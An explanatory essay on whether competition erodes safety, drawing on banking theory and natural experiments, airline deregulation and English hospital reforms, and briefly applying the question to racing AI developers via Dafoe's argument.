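# Does competition erode safety? Evidence from banks, airlines, hospitals and other industries, and what it implies for AI developers

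## What competition and safety mean here, and how one might affect the other

Economists have asked for decades whether competition makes firms less safe. The best-known argument concerns banks, where safety means staying solvent and able to repay depositors, but the question arises wherever a firm's products or facilities can do harm. Recently, people have asked the same question about AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

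Studies of different industries disagree about whether competition erodes safety. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) found that banks in the nineteenth-century United States took more risk and failed more often in towns where it was cheaper to open a new bank. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) found that after the US government began to let airlines choose their own fares and routes in 1978, the accident rate of the large carriers kept falling much as it had before. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reported that after English hospitals started to compete for patients in 2006, deaths from heart attacks fell faster in areas where patients had more hospitals to choose from. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because "competition" and "safety" each cover several things,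 and some because it is hard to change competition without changing something else.

### Competition and concentration

Competition is pressure from actual or possible rivals. Even the only bank in a town is under pressure if anyone with a modest sum can open another. An entry barrier is a cost or rule that makes it harder for a new firm to enter a market. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), published on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes a clear example from past American law. The founders of a national bank had to raise a minimum amount of capital, and the minimum was twice as high in towns with more than 6,000 inhabitants.

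Researchers cannot observe competitive pressure directly, so they use stand-ins such as the number of rivals, the ease of entry, the profit margin or the concentration of the market. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. The US Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which produce an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index is close to zero in a market of many small firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. American competition authorities generally consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

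A highly concentrated market can still be fiercely competitive. Suppose that two companies split a market evenly. The index is 50² + 50² = 5,000, nearly three times the threshold, but if customers can switch in an afternoon, a firm that falls slightly behind may lose most of its business, so both firms are under intense pressure. A low index can also be misleading. If twenty firms have 5 per cent each, the index is 20 × 25 = 500, but if each serves a different valley and no customer will cross the mountains, every firm has a monopoly. An antitrust lawyer would object, correctly, that twenty valleys are twenty markets, each with an index of 10,000. The index therefore depends heavily on how the market is defined.

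The US merger guidelines of 1984 included a similar reservation, that figures on shares and concentration "provide only the starting point" for judging what a merger will do to competition. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* quotes that sentence and blames it for years of laxer enforcement, so how much weight the index deserves is disputed. This matters for research on safety because two studies can reach opposite results without either being wrong, if one measured concentration and the other measured ease of entry.

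### Whose safety

Customer safety is the protection of people who buy or use the product, such as airline passengers and hospital patients. Third-party safety is the protection of people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the neighbours of a nuclear plant or a pedestrian in front of a car. Harm to third parties is a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. The distinction matters because only customers can respond to a known danger by taking their business elsewhere.

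Many industries put both groups at risk, and banks also put their owners at risk, who lose their stake if the bank fails. Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they have invested, so the rest of a large loss falls on depositors and other creditors, or on the taxpayer if the state steps in. Economists use the term moral hazard for the extra risk that people take when someone else bears part of the loss.

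Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance* that where safety and performance trade off, intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety, and that it can erode other things people value in the same way. (Allan Dafoe founded the research institute GovAI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*.) In an online discussion, a reader objected that this is not true of competition in general, because buyers of cars and baby products will pay more for safety and manufacturers advertise it. Where competition does reduce safety, the reader argued, it is usually because customers think the improvement is too small for its price. When another participant pointed out that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard, the reader replied that only 2 per cent of buyers had taken them when Ford offered them as a $27 option.

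The critic nonetheless expected competition to make AI less safe, but for a different reason. An unsafe AI system puts third parties at risk of harm. The critic thought AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers.

In his reply, Dafoe used "safety" to mean the part of safety that does not improve a firm's chance of winning. Safety that helps a firm win customers is already part of its performance, and competition will encourage it. He was thinking of the safety of the developer itself, and perhaps of the world, more than of the consumer. He then defined competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its own investment in winning, while its rival's investment stays the same. If the firm invests *x*, its rival invests *y*, and the firm wins with probability *p*(*x*, *y*), the pressure is ∂*p*/∂*x*. The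 pressure is zero in a lottery that ignores effort. It is also zero for a competitor so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and it can be very high when the two are nearly level.

Economists often model contests with the formula *p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*), where *p* is a firm's chance of winning, *x* is its spending and *y* is its rival's. If both firms spend 10, one more unit of spending raises a firm's chance from 50 to about 52.4 per cent. The extra unit adds about 0.9 of a percentage point if the firm spends 10 against a rival's 90, and about 0.1 if it spends 90 against 10. In a close race, then, a firm is most likely to value the gain above the safety that the same unit could have bought. Dafoe added that stronger pressure drives some competitors out, while those who stay invest more in winning and less in everything else. Fiercer competition can therefore increase concentration,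 which is one more reason to distrust the HHI as a measure of pressure.

In the rest of the reply, Dafoe agreed that externalities can make a race much worse, but denied that a race needs them to be harmful. His example was the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their own bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. If two equally matched bidders compete for a prize worth 100, in the textbook solution each bids a random amount between 0 and 100, averaging 50. Together they spend, on average, the full value of the prize. If they instead bid by putting themselves in danger, each rationally accepts a serious risk merely to keep up.

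The two positions are closer than they look. As Dafoe noted, whatever raises one racer's chance of winning lowers the other's, which harms someone outside the decision, though a rival rather than a bystander. If "externality" can include that harm, the critic's rule still holds. A bigger weakness is that the rule depends on buyers being able to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Rose points out that air travellers have trouble doing this when they book, so the market may supply less safety than fully informed customers would demand. Price competition could then erode customer safety even if no third party is affected.

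### Five mechanisms

Competition can act on safety through at least five mechanisms, which differ in who gets hurt and in what would stop them.

1. *Less to lose from failure.* Competition cuts a firm's expected profits, and the present value of those future profits, called charter value or franchise value, is what the owners forfeit if the firm fails or the authorities close it. With less at stake, they may be readier to gamble.
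2. *Less money for safety.* Thin margins leave less cash for maintenance and training. A firm that cannot easily borrow has to make up the difference somewhere, and a postponed repair is less visible than a cancelled service.
3. *Customers leaving unsafe firms.* Where customers can see which firms are dangerous, competition gives them somewhere else to go, and safety pays. Someone may do the looking for them: English family doctors refer many patients to the same hospitals and learn how they fared, which is why Cooper and colleagues expected hospitals to respond.
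4. *A prize for being first.* If the first firm to finish takes most of the reward, every week of testing puts the reward at risk. A rich firm feels this as keenly as a poor one, provided that its rival is close.
5. *Customers choosing lenient inspectors.* Some firms sell inspection itself, a vehicle emissions test for example, to customers who want to pass. An inspector who fails too many of them loses business to a more obliging one, and outsiders breathe the result.

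Only customers' freedom to leave makes firms safer, and competition authorities rely on it. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that when the hospital group OhioHealth tried to buy Fairfield Medical Center, a struggling competitor in Ohio, the Federal Trade Commission was concerned about lower quality of care as well as higher costs, and the parties abandoned the deal. The other four mechanisms make firms more dangerous, and several mechanisms can operate in one firm at once. A fare war may leave an airline with less money to spend on its engines, but also with more passengers who would leave after a crash, and so more reason to prevent one. Theory does not settle which effect is larger. The answer also depends on whether there is a safety floor, a minimum standard that an authority enforces on every firm, because it limits how much the harmful mechanisms can reduce safety.

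### Separating competition from everything else

Comparing markets that have many competitors with markets that have few can mislead. New banks open in towns where business is booming, and a boom itself encourages generous lending, so a link between the number of banks and the growth of credit may reflect the boom rather than competition. Liberty Street Economics describes the ideal experiment, which would assign entry barriers at random to identical markets. No government will allow that, so researchers look instead for a natural experiment, in which a rule or an event changes competition for some firms and not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their safety.

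Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a rule's cutoff with cases just below it. A town of 6,100 people differs little from one of 5,900, but under the American banking law the founders of a new national bank in the larger town needed twice the capital. The rule applied only to new banks, so if existing banks in the two towns behaved differently, the most likely reason is that those in the smaller town faced a greater threat from new competitors. Researchers must choose how far from the cutoff to look, and a wider window includes more towns but makes them less similar. Carlson and his co-authors narrowed theirs from 6,000 inhabitants on either side of the cutoff to 1,000 and found that the estimated effect on lending stayed about the same, though with so few towns left it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Regression discontinuity is also most informative about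 places near the cutoff, so these results may not show what easier entry would have done to banks in New York City.

Difference-in-differences suits reforms that affect some places more than others. Suppose that after a reform lets patients choose their hospital, deaths per hundred heart-attack patients fall from 15 to 11 in areas with many hospitals and from 15 to 13 in areas with one. A before-and-after comparison in the areas with many hospitals would attribute the whole fall of four to the reform. But deaths fell by two even where patients had no choice of hospital, presumably because of better drugs or more money, which leaves a fall of two to attribute to competition. This estimate is valid only if both kinds of area would have improved at the same pace without the reform. If areas with many hospitals were already improving faster, the estimate would include some of that earlier trend.

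Another difficulty for the English study was that the reform reached every part of the country to some degree, so Cooper and colleagues had no untouched group. They instead compared areas more exposed to the reform with areas less exposed, measuring exposure by the number and size of the hospitals patients could realistically choose among. Their model allowed the trend in deaths to change in mid-2006, when the incentives began to take effect, partly to show that areas with more and less choice had followed similar trends until then.

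Such a design cannot separate the effects of changes that happen together, and reforms that increase competition nearly always change something else. English patients received published information on quality along with the right to choose. Successful hospitals gained more freedom to manage themselves, and private clinics began to treat public patients. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains that hospitals also moved from prices negotiated with local health agencies to prices fixed by regulation. Health spending surged over the same years, but this probably benefited the whole country and so largely cancels out in the comparison. The fixed prices still affect the comparison, because a hospital that cannot undercut its neighbour has little except quality to compete on.

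The effect of competition on safety is harder to isolate for American airlines. The 1978 act deregulated them all at once, leaving no comparison group, so Rose had to compare later accident rates with a trend fitted to 1955–1977. Meanwhile, airlines routed more passengers through hubs, which added a take-off and landing for some; small commuter carriers replaced jets on routes with few passengers; and a strike in 1981 left the country with fewer air traffic controllers. *Impacts of Airline Deregulation* (Peterson, 2018) also describes layoffs, billions in losses for shareholders, and many companies entering and leaving the industry.

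Deregulation did not change airline safety law. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, stresses that federal safety standards stayed as strict as before and that the Federal Aviation Administration kept its mandate. The agency tightened the rules for commuter airlines at about the time of the reform, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. A naive before-and-after comparison would credit competition with that fall. The American record is good evidence of how airlines respond to more competition when minimum safety standards are in force, but not of how they would respond without them.

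## Theory: why a less profitable bank may take more risk, and why it may not

Bank failures were rare in the United States in the 1970s. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) reports that roughly 130 banks failed each year between 1982 and 1991. Savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, also had a crisis. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz) estimates their losses at $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of GDP. Many economists blamed deposit insurance, which repays depositors when a bank fails. But the United States had insured deposits since 1933, so insurance alone could not explain why the trouble came when it did. According to the charter-value hypothesis, it came then because competition had made banks less profitable, so their owners had less to lose if a bank failed.

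### Why a bank's owners may want to gamble

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Suppose a bank holds assets of 100, of which depositors supplied 95 and the owners supplied 5, which is the bank's capital. If the assets keep their value, the owners' stake is worth 5. Now suppose the owners swap the assets for a bet that is equally likely to end at 110 or 80. The bet destroys value, because its average outcome is 95. If it succeeds, the owners' stake is worth 15. If it fails, the bank is 15 short of what it owes its depositors, but limited liability means the owners don't have to cover the shortfall, so their stake is worth zero. The bet therefore raises the average value of their stake from 5 to 7.5.

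Depositors who understood this would withdraw their money or demand more interest, which would make the bet less attractive to the bank. Deposit insurance removes their reason to do either. If the insurer also charges every bank the same premium, a bank that gambles pays no more for its funds than one that doesn't. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) starts from this moral hazard.

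Deposit insurance makes the problem worse but does not create it. Allen and Gale (2003) point out in *Competition and Financial Stability* that the owners of any firm that runs on borrowed money face the same temptation, and banks borrow far more than most firms. Abolishing the insurance might not help much, because governments tend to rescue depositors in a crisis whether or not they promised to. Hellmann and colleagues relay a commentator's remark that even countries without formal deposit insurance have it in practice.

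The harder thing to explain is why insured banks behaved as well as they did for nearly fifty years.

### The charter-value argument

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, argued that the standard account had left out the value of a bank's charter, the official licence to operate, which the owners lose if the bank becomes insolvent. If the charter is valuable enough, they may become extremely cautious. As its value falls, gambling is more likely to be the better strategy. Marcus warned that deregulation was making charters less valuable by making it easier for new banks to enter the market, and that more banks would become insolvent unless the government offset this.

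The argument depends on several premises, each of which can fail. One is that the authorities take an insolvent bank away from its owners. If supervisors let it stay open, the owners have nothing left to lose and good reason to bet on a recovery, which economists call gambling on resurrection. Hellmann and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a regulator inspects every balance sheet at the end of each period and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors, but real regulators have often been slower.

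The charter must also be worth something for the threat of losing it to have any effect. Suarez says its value might come from a convenient location, knowledge about customers, a reputation, the trouble of switching banks, or laws that keep competitors out. Under perfect competition, none of these produces profit above the ordinary return on capital, so the charter is worth nothing.

The next premise, that competition reduces these profits, is hardly controversial. The theory also requires that the people who choose the bank's loans care about profits years away. Keeley's version adds that a bank can increase its risk by buying riskier assets or by operating with less capital, and he tested for both in American data.

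A small calculation shows how the premises work together. This is an illustration with invented numbers. A prudent bank earns a margin *m* every year. Alternatively, it can make a gamble that pays *m* + 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise bankrupts it. The owners value a unit of profit next year at 0.9 of a unit today, so the charter of a prudent bank is worth

*V* = *m* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*m*.

Prudence is worth *m* + 0.9*V*, this year's margin plus the discounted value of still having the charter next year. A single gamble is worth 0.9 × (*m* + 3 + 0.9*V*), because the owners receive nothing if the bank fails. Prudence is at least as good as gambling if

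*m* + 0.9*V* ≥ 0.9 × (*m* + 3 + 0.9*V*),

which simplifies to *m* ≥ 2.7.

At a margin of 3, prudence is worth 30 and the gamble 29.7, so the bank stays prudent. If competition cuts the margin to 2, prudence is worth 20 and the gamble 20.7, so it gambles. The gamble raises the year's expected profit by nearly the same amount at both margins, 2.4 at a margin of 3 and 2.5 at a margin of 2. But the expected loss of future profits, one tenth of 0.9*V*, falls from 2.7 to 1.8.

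The gamble is still a bad one for everybody else. If a failure costs the deposit insurer 40, a one-in-ten chance of failure costs it 4 a year on average, which is more than the owners gain even before they count the future profits they are risking.

In the illustration, the bank stays prudent when its margin falls from 4 to 3 but starts to gamble when the margin falls from 2.8 to 2.6. Suarez emphasises this kind of threshold, and his own model has a similar switch between safe and risky behaviour. He suggests that it could explain why solvency problems appeared so suddenly in American banking after years of small changes in regulation and the economy. The threshold also means that a study which finds no effect of competition on safety may have looked only at banks comfortably above it.

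The owners' patience matters as much as the bank's profit. If they value next year's profit at 0.8 rather than 0.9, *V* is only 5*m*, and the margin needed to keep the bank prudent doubles to 5.4. However profitable the bank is, the fear of losing its charter does little to restrain owners who plan to sell next year at a price that does not reflect the risk.

### Capital requirements and ceilings on deposit rates

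Marcus and Keeley used one-period models and treated the charter's value as given. Hellmann and colleagues (2000) derived that value from competition between banks. In their model, banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, and the outcome depends on how readily depositors move. Let ε be the percentage by which a bank's deposits grow when it raises its interest rate by one per cent of the current rate. A prudent bank with no capital then pays its depositors a share ε/(ε + 1) of what its assets earn. If the assets earn 10 and ε is 1, the bank pays out 5 and keeps 5. If ε is 9, it pays out 9 and keeps 1. As ε grows without limit, the bank's profit and the charter's value both approach zero.

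Their condition for prudence generalises the one in the illustration. A bank stays prudent only if the extra profit it expects from gambling for one period is no larger than the discounted franchise value multiplied by the chance of losing it. Once competition is strong enough, an outcome in which all banks are prudent cannot last. In the only symmetric equilibrium, every bank gambles and holds no capital.

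The usual remedy is a capital requirement, which forces the owners to put more of their own money into the bank. They then have more to lose if it fails, and so more reason to be careful. Hellmann and colleagues agree, but they add an opposing effect that earlier analyses had missed. Capital is expensive because investors could earn more on it elsewhere, so requiring more of it reduces the bank's profits in every future year. This lowers the franchise value that was keeping the owners prudent.

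We can extend the illustration to show both effects. Take a bank with a margin of 2.8, for which prudence is worth 28 and the gamble 27.9. The regulator now requires additional capital of 5, which the owners lose if the bank fails. Suppose that holding this capital costs them 0.3 a year more than it earns. The margin falls to 2.5, prudence is worth 25 and the gamble 24.7, so the requirement has increased the advantage of prudence from 0.1 to 0.3. If holding the capital instead costs 0.7 a year more than it earns, the margin falls to 2.1. Prudence is then worth 21 and the gamble 21.1, so the bank gambles, even though the rule was intended to make it safer.

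Hellmann and colleagues prove that the harmful effect is larger when owners are sufficiently farsighted, since such owners give the most weight to the lost future profits. The proof assumes that capital is costly. They defend this assumption by noting that if capital cost nothing, regulators would demand plenty of it, banks would not object, and moral hazard in banking would hardly be a problem. In the more ordinary case of less farsighted owners, a high enough capital requirement does prevent gambling, but it costs more than necessary.

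The reason is that banks are still free to bid for each other's depositors. Suppose every bank is prudent but would do equally well by gambling with the same deposits. If one bank then offers slightly more interest, it can draw deposits from its rivals and gamble with all the deposits it holds. The gamble earns more this year than a prudent loan, so each additional deposit is worth more to this bank than to a prudent one. To prevent gambling, the regulator must therefore require more capital than it would if deposits stayed where they were.

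A ceiling on deposit rates directly prevents banks from outbidding each other for deposits. Hellmann and colleagues show that, for any policy that relies on capital requirements alone, some combination of a ceiling and a lower capital requirement gives depositors the same return and banks more profit. Limiting the number of banks would also raise franchise value, but it is a poorer substitute for a ceiling because the remaining banks could still outbid each other.

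They acknowledge practical difficulties with the ceilings. When American banks were subject to such ceilings in the 1960s and 1970s, they competed instead by giving away toasters, opening branches and advertising, which used up part of the profit the ceilings were supposed to protect. Households in a rich country can also move their savings to money-market funds, which the ceiling does not cover. And the government must work out where to set the ceiling.

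The United States abolished its ceilings on deposit rates before the savings and loan crisis, which fits the theory. But liberalisation often changed more than competition, as the airline and hospital reforms did. Hellmann and colleagues note that in East Asia it also let banks gamble in new ways, such as by trading derivatives and lending on real estate, and that supervision often got worse at the same time.

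The harm that competition for deposits can do depends on who pays for the risk. Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, modeled two banks with differentiated services and varied both the intensity of competition and the deposit insurance. Without insurance, depositors who can see a bank's risk demand compensation for it. Even then, intense competition pushes deposit rates too high if a failure seriously damages outsiders, for example by disrupting payments or casting doubt on other banks. With insurance at a flat premium, rates can be too high even if failure harms no outsiders.

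A premium that rises with risk works much better. In the model of Matutes and Vives, it removes the advantage that limited liability gives owners, and it produces lower deposit rates and fewer failures than having no insurance. In the earlier illustration, an insurer who foresaw the gamble and charged its full expected cost of 4 would stop it, whether the margin was 3 or 2. Banks can still take too much risk, because the premium covers the insurer's losses but not the damage to third parties. Setting the premium also requires someone to observe the risk. Where nobody can, a limit on deposit rates may not be enough, and Matutes and Vives find a case for restricting what banks may invest in as well.

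### When borrowers choose the risk

In all of these models, banks compete for deposits but not for borrowers. Each bank chooses among assets whose returns do not depend on the number of banks. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the existing theory fragile for this reason. When they added a loan market in which borrowers choose how risky their projects are, the conclusion reversed. In their model, having fewer banks leads to higher interest rates on loans. Borrowers respond by taking more risk, more of them default, and the banks become more likely to fail.

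The borrower is in the same position towards the bank as the bank's owners are towards its depositors. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. The safer one returns 120 with probability 0.95, and the riskier one returns 122 with probability 0.8. Both return nothing if they fail. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the borrower owes 106, so its expected profit is 0.95 × 14 = 13.3 from the safer project and 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 from the riskier one, and it chooses the safer. At 12 per cent, it owes 112 and the expected profits are 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 and 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the borrower switches to the riskier project, and the chance of default rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

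A bank that knew all this about a single borrower would keep the rate just low enough to prevent the switch. But borrowers differ, and a bank that cannot tell them apart has to offer many of them the same rate. A bank with market power may then set a rate high enough that some borrowers switch, because it collects more interest from the rest.

So whether competition makes a bank riskier or safer depends on what the bank invests in. *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) contrasts buying government bonds, whose returns the bank can't affect, with lending, where the terms of the loan affect what the borrower does. Because real banks do both, the paper extends both models by letting banks hold safe bonds alongside their riskier investments. A bank with enough bonds can repay its depositors even if all its other investments fail, and some banks in the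 model choose to hold that many.

Under the usual notion of equilibrium, in which each bank does the best it can given what the others do, more banks still meant more risk in the charter-value model and less risk in the other. But Boyd and colleagues also tried a different notion, in which banks end up at whichever outcome they like best as a group, and then even the charter-value model predicted less risk with more competition. Its best-known conclusion therefore depends on how banks behave towards each other, as well as on the market in which they compete.

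In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, a working paper that preceded the 2005 article, De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) argued that the charter-value literature had made regulators and central bankers less favourable to competition and encouraged them to respond to instability with mergers. If expensive loans make borrowers reckless, such mergers could cause the failures they were meant to prevent.

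### Why the relationship may be U-shaped

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, found that the reversal leaves out an effect. In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, all loans succeed or fail together, so a bank fails exactly when its borrowers do. In reality, some borrowers default while others pay, and the interest from those who pay helps cover the losses on the rest. Lower loan rates therefore make each borrower safer, which Martinez-Miera and Repullo call the risk-shifting effect, but they also reduce the income that absorbs losses, which is the margin effect.

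Suppose a bank has no capital, pays no interest on its deposits, and recovers half of any loan that defaults. If it charges an interest rate *i*, it survives as long as no more than *i*/(*i* + 0.5) of its loans default. The expected default rates in the table are invented, but they fall as the interest rate falls, consistent with the risk-shifting effect.

| Interest rate on loans | Expected share of defaults | Largest share the bank survives | Second figure divided into third |
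|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 19.4% | 1.9 |
| 6% | 4% | 10.7% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 3% | 3.8% | 1.3 |

When competition lowers the loan rate from 12 to 6 per cent, defaults fall faster than the bank's cushion against losses does, so the bank becomes safer. At 6 per cent, it could survive nearly three times the defaults it expects. When the rate falls further, to 2 per cent, borrowers become only slightly safer but the bank loses most of its cushion, and a mildly bad year would bankrupt it.

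Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that this pattern holds fairly generally. The risk of failure usually follows a U-shaped curve as the number of banks increases. New competitors make banks safer in a market close to monopoly and more dangerous in a market that is already very competitive. The effect depends on how closely defaults are correlated. If all the defaults happen together, the cushion is useless and only the safety of the borrowers counts, which is the case Boyd and de Nicoló studied. The more independent the defaults are, the more the cushion matters.

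If the relationship is U-shaped, a study of concentrated markets and a study of competitive ones could find opposite effects and both be correct. The U shape also makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any result fits some part of it. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance which side of the minimum a market is on, and the theory gives no general number of banks at which the curve turns.

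The margin effect also differs from the charter-value argument in that it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to gamble. A carefully run bank with a loan rate of 2 per cent may still fail, because it has so little income to set against its losses. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, a later reply to the charter-value literature, shows in a model that a bank with thin margins may choose safer loans because it is so close to failure. Competition still makes banks less stable in this model, because the direct effect of lower margins outweighs the extra caution. Strong competition can also weaken the incentive to build up a reserve of capital. A researcher who measured only the riskiness of new loans could mistakenly conclude that competition had made such banks safer.

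### Contagion, and whether every failure is bad

Allen and Gale developed a charter-value model in which banks bid up deposit rates and take more risk when there are more of them. But after comparing a wider range of models, they concluded that the relationship between competition and stability is too complicated to describe as a simple trade-off.

One of their models concerns contagion, the spread of trouble from one bank to others. If there are very many banks, none can affect the price of ready cash in the market where banks lend to each other, so none has a reason to supply more to calm the market. A small shock can then bring down the whole system. A large bank in a concentrated market knows that it can affect the price, so it may supply enough cash to stop the panic, purely to save itself. In this model, concentration makes banks safer, but not through charter value.

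Another model also gives a reason not to judge competition by the number of banks. If customers find it hard to search for a better offer, many banks with one office each may all charge the monopoly price, while two banks with branches in every location may compete the price down to cost.

Allen and Gale also questioned whether regulators should try to prevent every failure. Where banks compete by developing new products and the best one takes the market, the losers fail, and protecting them can waste money or discourage innovation. In their benchmark model, which assumes complete financial markets, some failures are necessary for efficiency. They stress that this benchmark leaves out unemployment and the costs of bankruptcy. These omissions are large, since the studies they cite put the average cost of a banking crisis to the public finances at 16 per cent of GDP. Still, crises come perhaps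 once in a decade or a few decades, while customers bear the cost of weak competition every year. Even if the charter-value argument were entirely correct, the safety gained by making banks more profitable would have to be worth that continuing cost.

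## Natural experiments in banking: changes in the cost of entry

In theory, competition can make banks either riskier or safer, so we need evidence to tell which happens. The best single test uses an American rule on the minimum capital of new national banks. Under federal acts of 1863 and 1864, founders needed $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 inhabitants, $100,000 in a larger town, and $200,000 in a city of more than 50,000. Carlson and colleagues studied how a town's existing banks behaved once the higher requirement above 6,000 made it harder for new banks to open.

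### How the rule divided similar towns

The minimum capital was a dollar amount, not a share of the bank's assets. Once open, a bank could take as many deposits as people would bring, so the rule raised the cost of entry without limiting how much a bank could borrow. The rule mattered to most founders, since about two-thirds of new national banks opened with exactly the minimum.

The capital requirement depended on a town's population in the latest census, so the cost of entry changed only when a new census came out. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 inhabitants in 1870 and 7,094 in 1880. After the 1880 census, a new national bank there needed $100,000 in capital, while an existing bank could keep operating with $50,000.

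Carlson and his co-authors digitised the annual balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904. They studied about 1,700 towns that had at least one national bank and fewer than 6,000 inhabitants at the previous census, and compared the 285 that passed 6,000 in 1870, 1880 or 1890 with those that stayed below it. Each town was nearly a separate market, because the law allowed each bank only one office and the next town with a bank was on average about 10 kilometres away, a long trip before cars. More than 95 per cent of the towns had only one or two national banks.

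Towns within 1,000 inhabitants of the 6,000 cutoff had similar past growth, railway access and numbers of banks on either side of it, though the counties around the larger towns had fewer farms. Populations also did not bunch just above 6,000, as they might have if local bankers had persuaded census-takers to inflate their counts to keep competitors out.

### Entry and lending

*A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces nearly all of the published analysis using the original data and code. In these estimates, a town just above the population cutoff gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks over the next ten years than a town just below it. That difference is large relative to the average gain in the sample, which was only 0.21 banks per town. In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues show about 0.35 new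 banks per town just below the cutoff and 0.1 just above it, so the higher requirement apparently kept out most of the banks that would otherwise have come. When they repeated the calculation with false cutoffs between 4,000 and 8,000 inhabitants, the drop in entry was largest at the true one.

Founders who could not raise $100,000 might have turned to a state charter, which usually required less capital. But the number of new state banks did not change by a statistically significant amount, and national banks held more than 80 per cent of banking assets in 1881.

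The higher barrier also slowed lending. Over the decade, loans at existing banks in towns just above the line grew 12 to 15 percentage points less than at those just below it, against average growth of 27 per cent. Deposits grew more slowly too. The gap in loan growth was 14 to 18 points even in towns where no bank entered during the decade. Carlson and colleagues also found that lending slowed immediately after the 1880 census, before many new banks would have had time to open. They infer that where entry was cheap, existing banks lent more to leave less business for newcomers.

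The comparison of towns without entrants needs some caution, because the rule itself influenced which towns had none. In a town below the line that attracted no new bank, the existing bank may already have expanded especially aggressively. The evidence from the timing of the slowdown does not have this weakness, though it comes from a single census.

### Capital and failures

Banks protected by the higher entry barrier ended the decade with more capital, the money put up by their owners. In the published estimates, their capital was about 3 percentage points higher relative to assets, on an average of 29 per cent, and 10 to 12 points higher relative to loans, though both results are statistically weak. These banks were also about 8 percentage points less likely to hold a substantial amount of property seized from borrowers who had defaulted, which suggests that they had made fewer bad loans.

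They also failed less often. A failure here means that the authorities judged a bank insolvent and appointed a receiver, and the period includes two severe banking panics, in 1873 and 1893. The published estimate is that failure was 7 to 9 percentage points less likely over ten years in towns just above the line. The estimates changed between versions of the study:

| Effect of the higher entry barrier over ten years | 2019 draft | 2020 slides | 2022 article |
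|---|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.25 to 0.3 fewer | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
| Loan growth of existing banks | 13 to 15 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower | 12 to 15 points lower |
| Capital relative to assets | 4 to 5 points higher | 4 to 5 points higher | about 3 points higher |
| Failure of existing banks | about 5 points lower | 6 points lower | 7 to 9 points lower |

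A reduction of 5 or even 8 percentage points is possible although only 4 per cent of banks failed in a decade, because the two figures describe different groups of banks. The 4 per cent is an average over the whole sample, and most of those banks were in towns with far fewer than 6,000 people. The reduction is the difference in failure rates between banks just below the line and banks just above it. As an invented example, suppose that 3,000 banks in smaller towns failed at a rate of 3.5 per cent, 400 banks just below the line at 8.5 per cent and 250 banks just above it at 0.5 per cent. The average would be 3.8 per cent and the gap at the line would be 8 points. In the 2019 draft, the failure rate was above 5 per cent just below the line and close to zero just above it.

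Banks just below the line may have failed more often than average because they faced more new competitors. Larger towns attracted more new banks, and a town of 5,900 had both enough business to attract a new bank and the lower cost of entry.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The main published estimate uses about 1,100 observations of banks near the line, which would include only about 45 failures if these banks failed at the average rate. In the slides Carlson and colleagues presented in December 2020, the estimate of 6 points has a standard error of about 2, so the data are reasonably compatible with an effect anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

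### Gambling without deposit insurance

Banks in this study that faced a greater threat of entry took more risk, even though they had no deposit insurance, no central bank to lend to them in a crisis and no prospect of a government rescue. Their shareholders also had more to lose than those of a modern company. If a national bank failed, they could lose both their investment and personal property worth up to the book value of their shares.

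Economists had used the charter-value argument mainly to explain the behaviour of insured banks, but this evidence supports Allen and Gale's view that borrowed money creates the temptation to gamble even where nobody insures the lenders. For owners to profit from such a gamble, depositors must have accepted interest rates too low to compensate them fully for the risk, even though their own savings were at stake. Carlson and colleagues also report that banks behind higher barriers to entry were less likely to close voluntarily in bad times, as one would expect if their charters were worth more. In 1876, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the national banks, had similarly linked entry to profit, arguing that setting up small banks in large cities weakened the existing ones and divided the business until none of them earned much.

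Still, the study did not measure charter values or the riskiness of individual loans, and other mechanisms could produce the same failures. A bank that expands its lending quickly to keep a competitor out will probably accept weaker borrowers, even if its owners don't intend to gamble. It may also earn a smaller margin on each loan and so have less income to absorb losses, the margin effect that Martinez-Miera and Repullo described.

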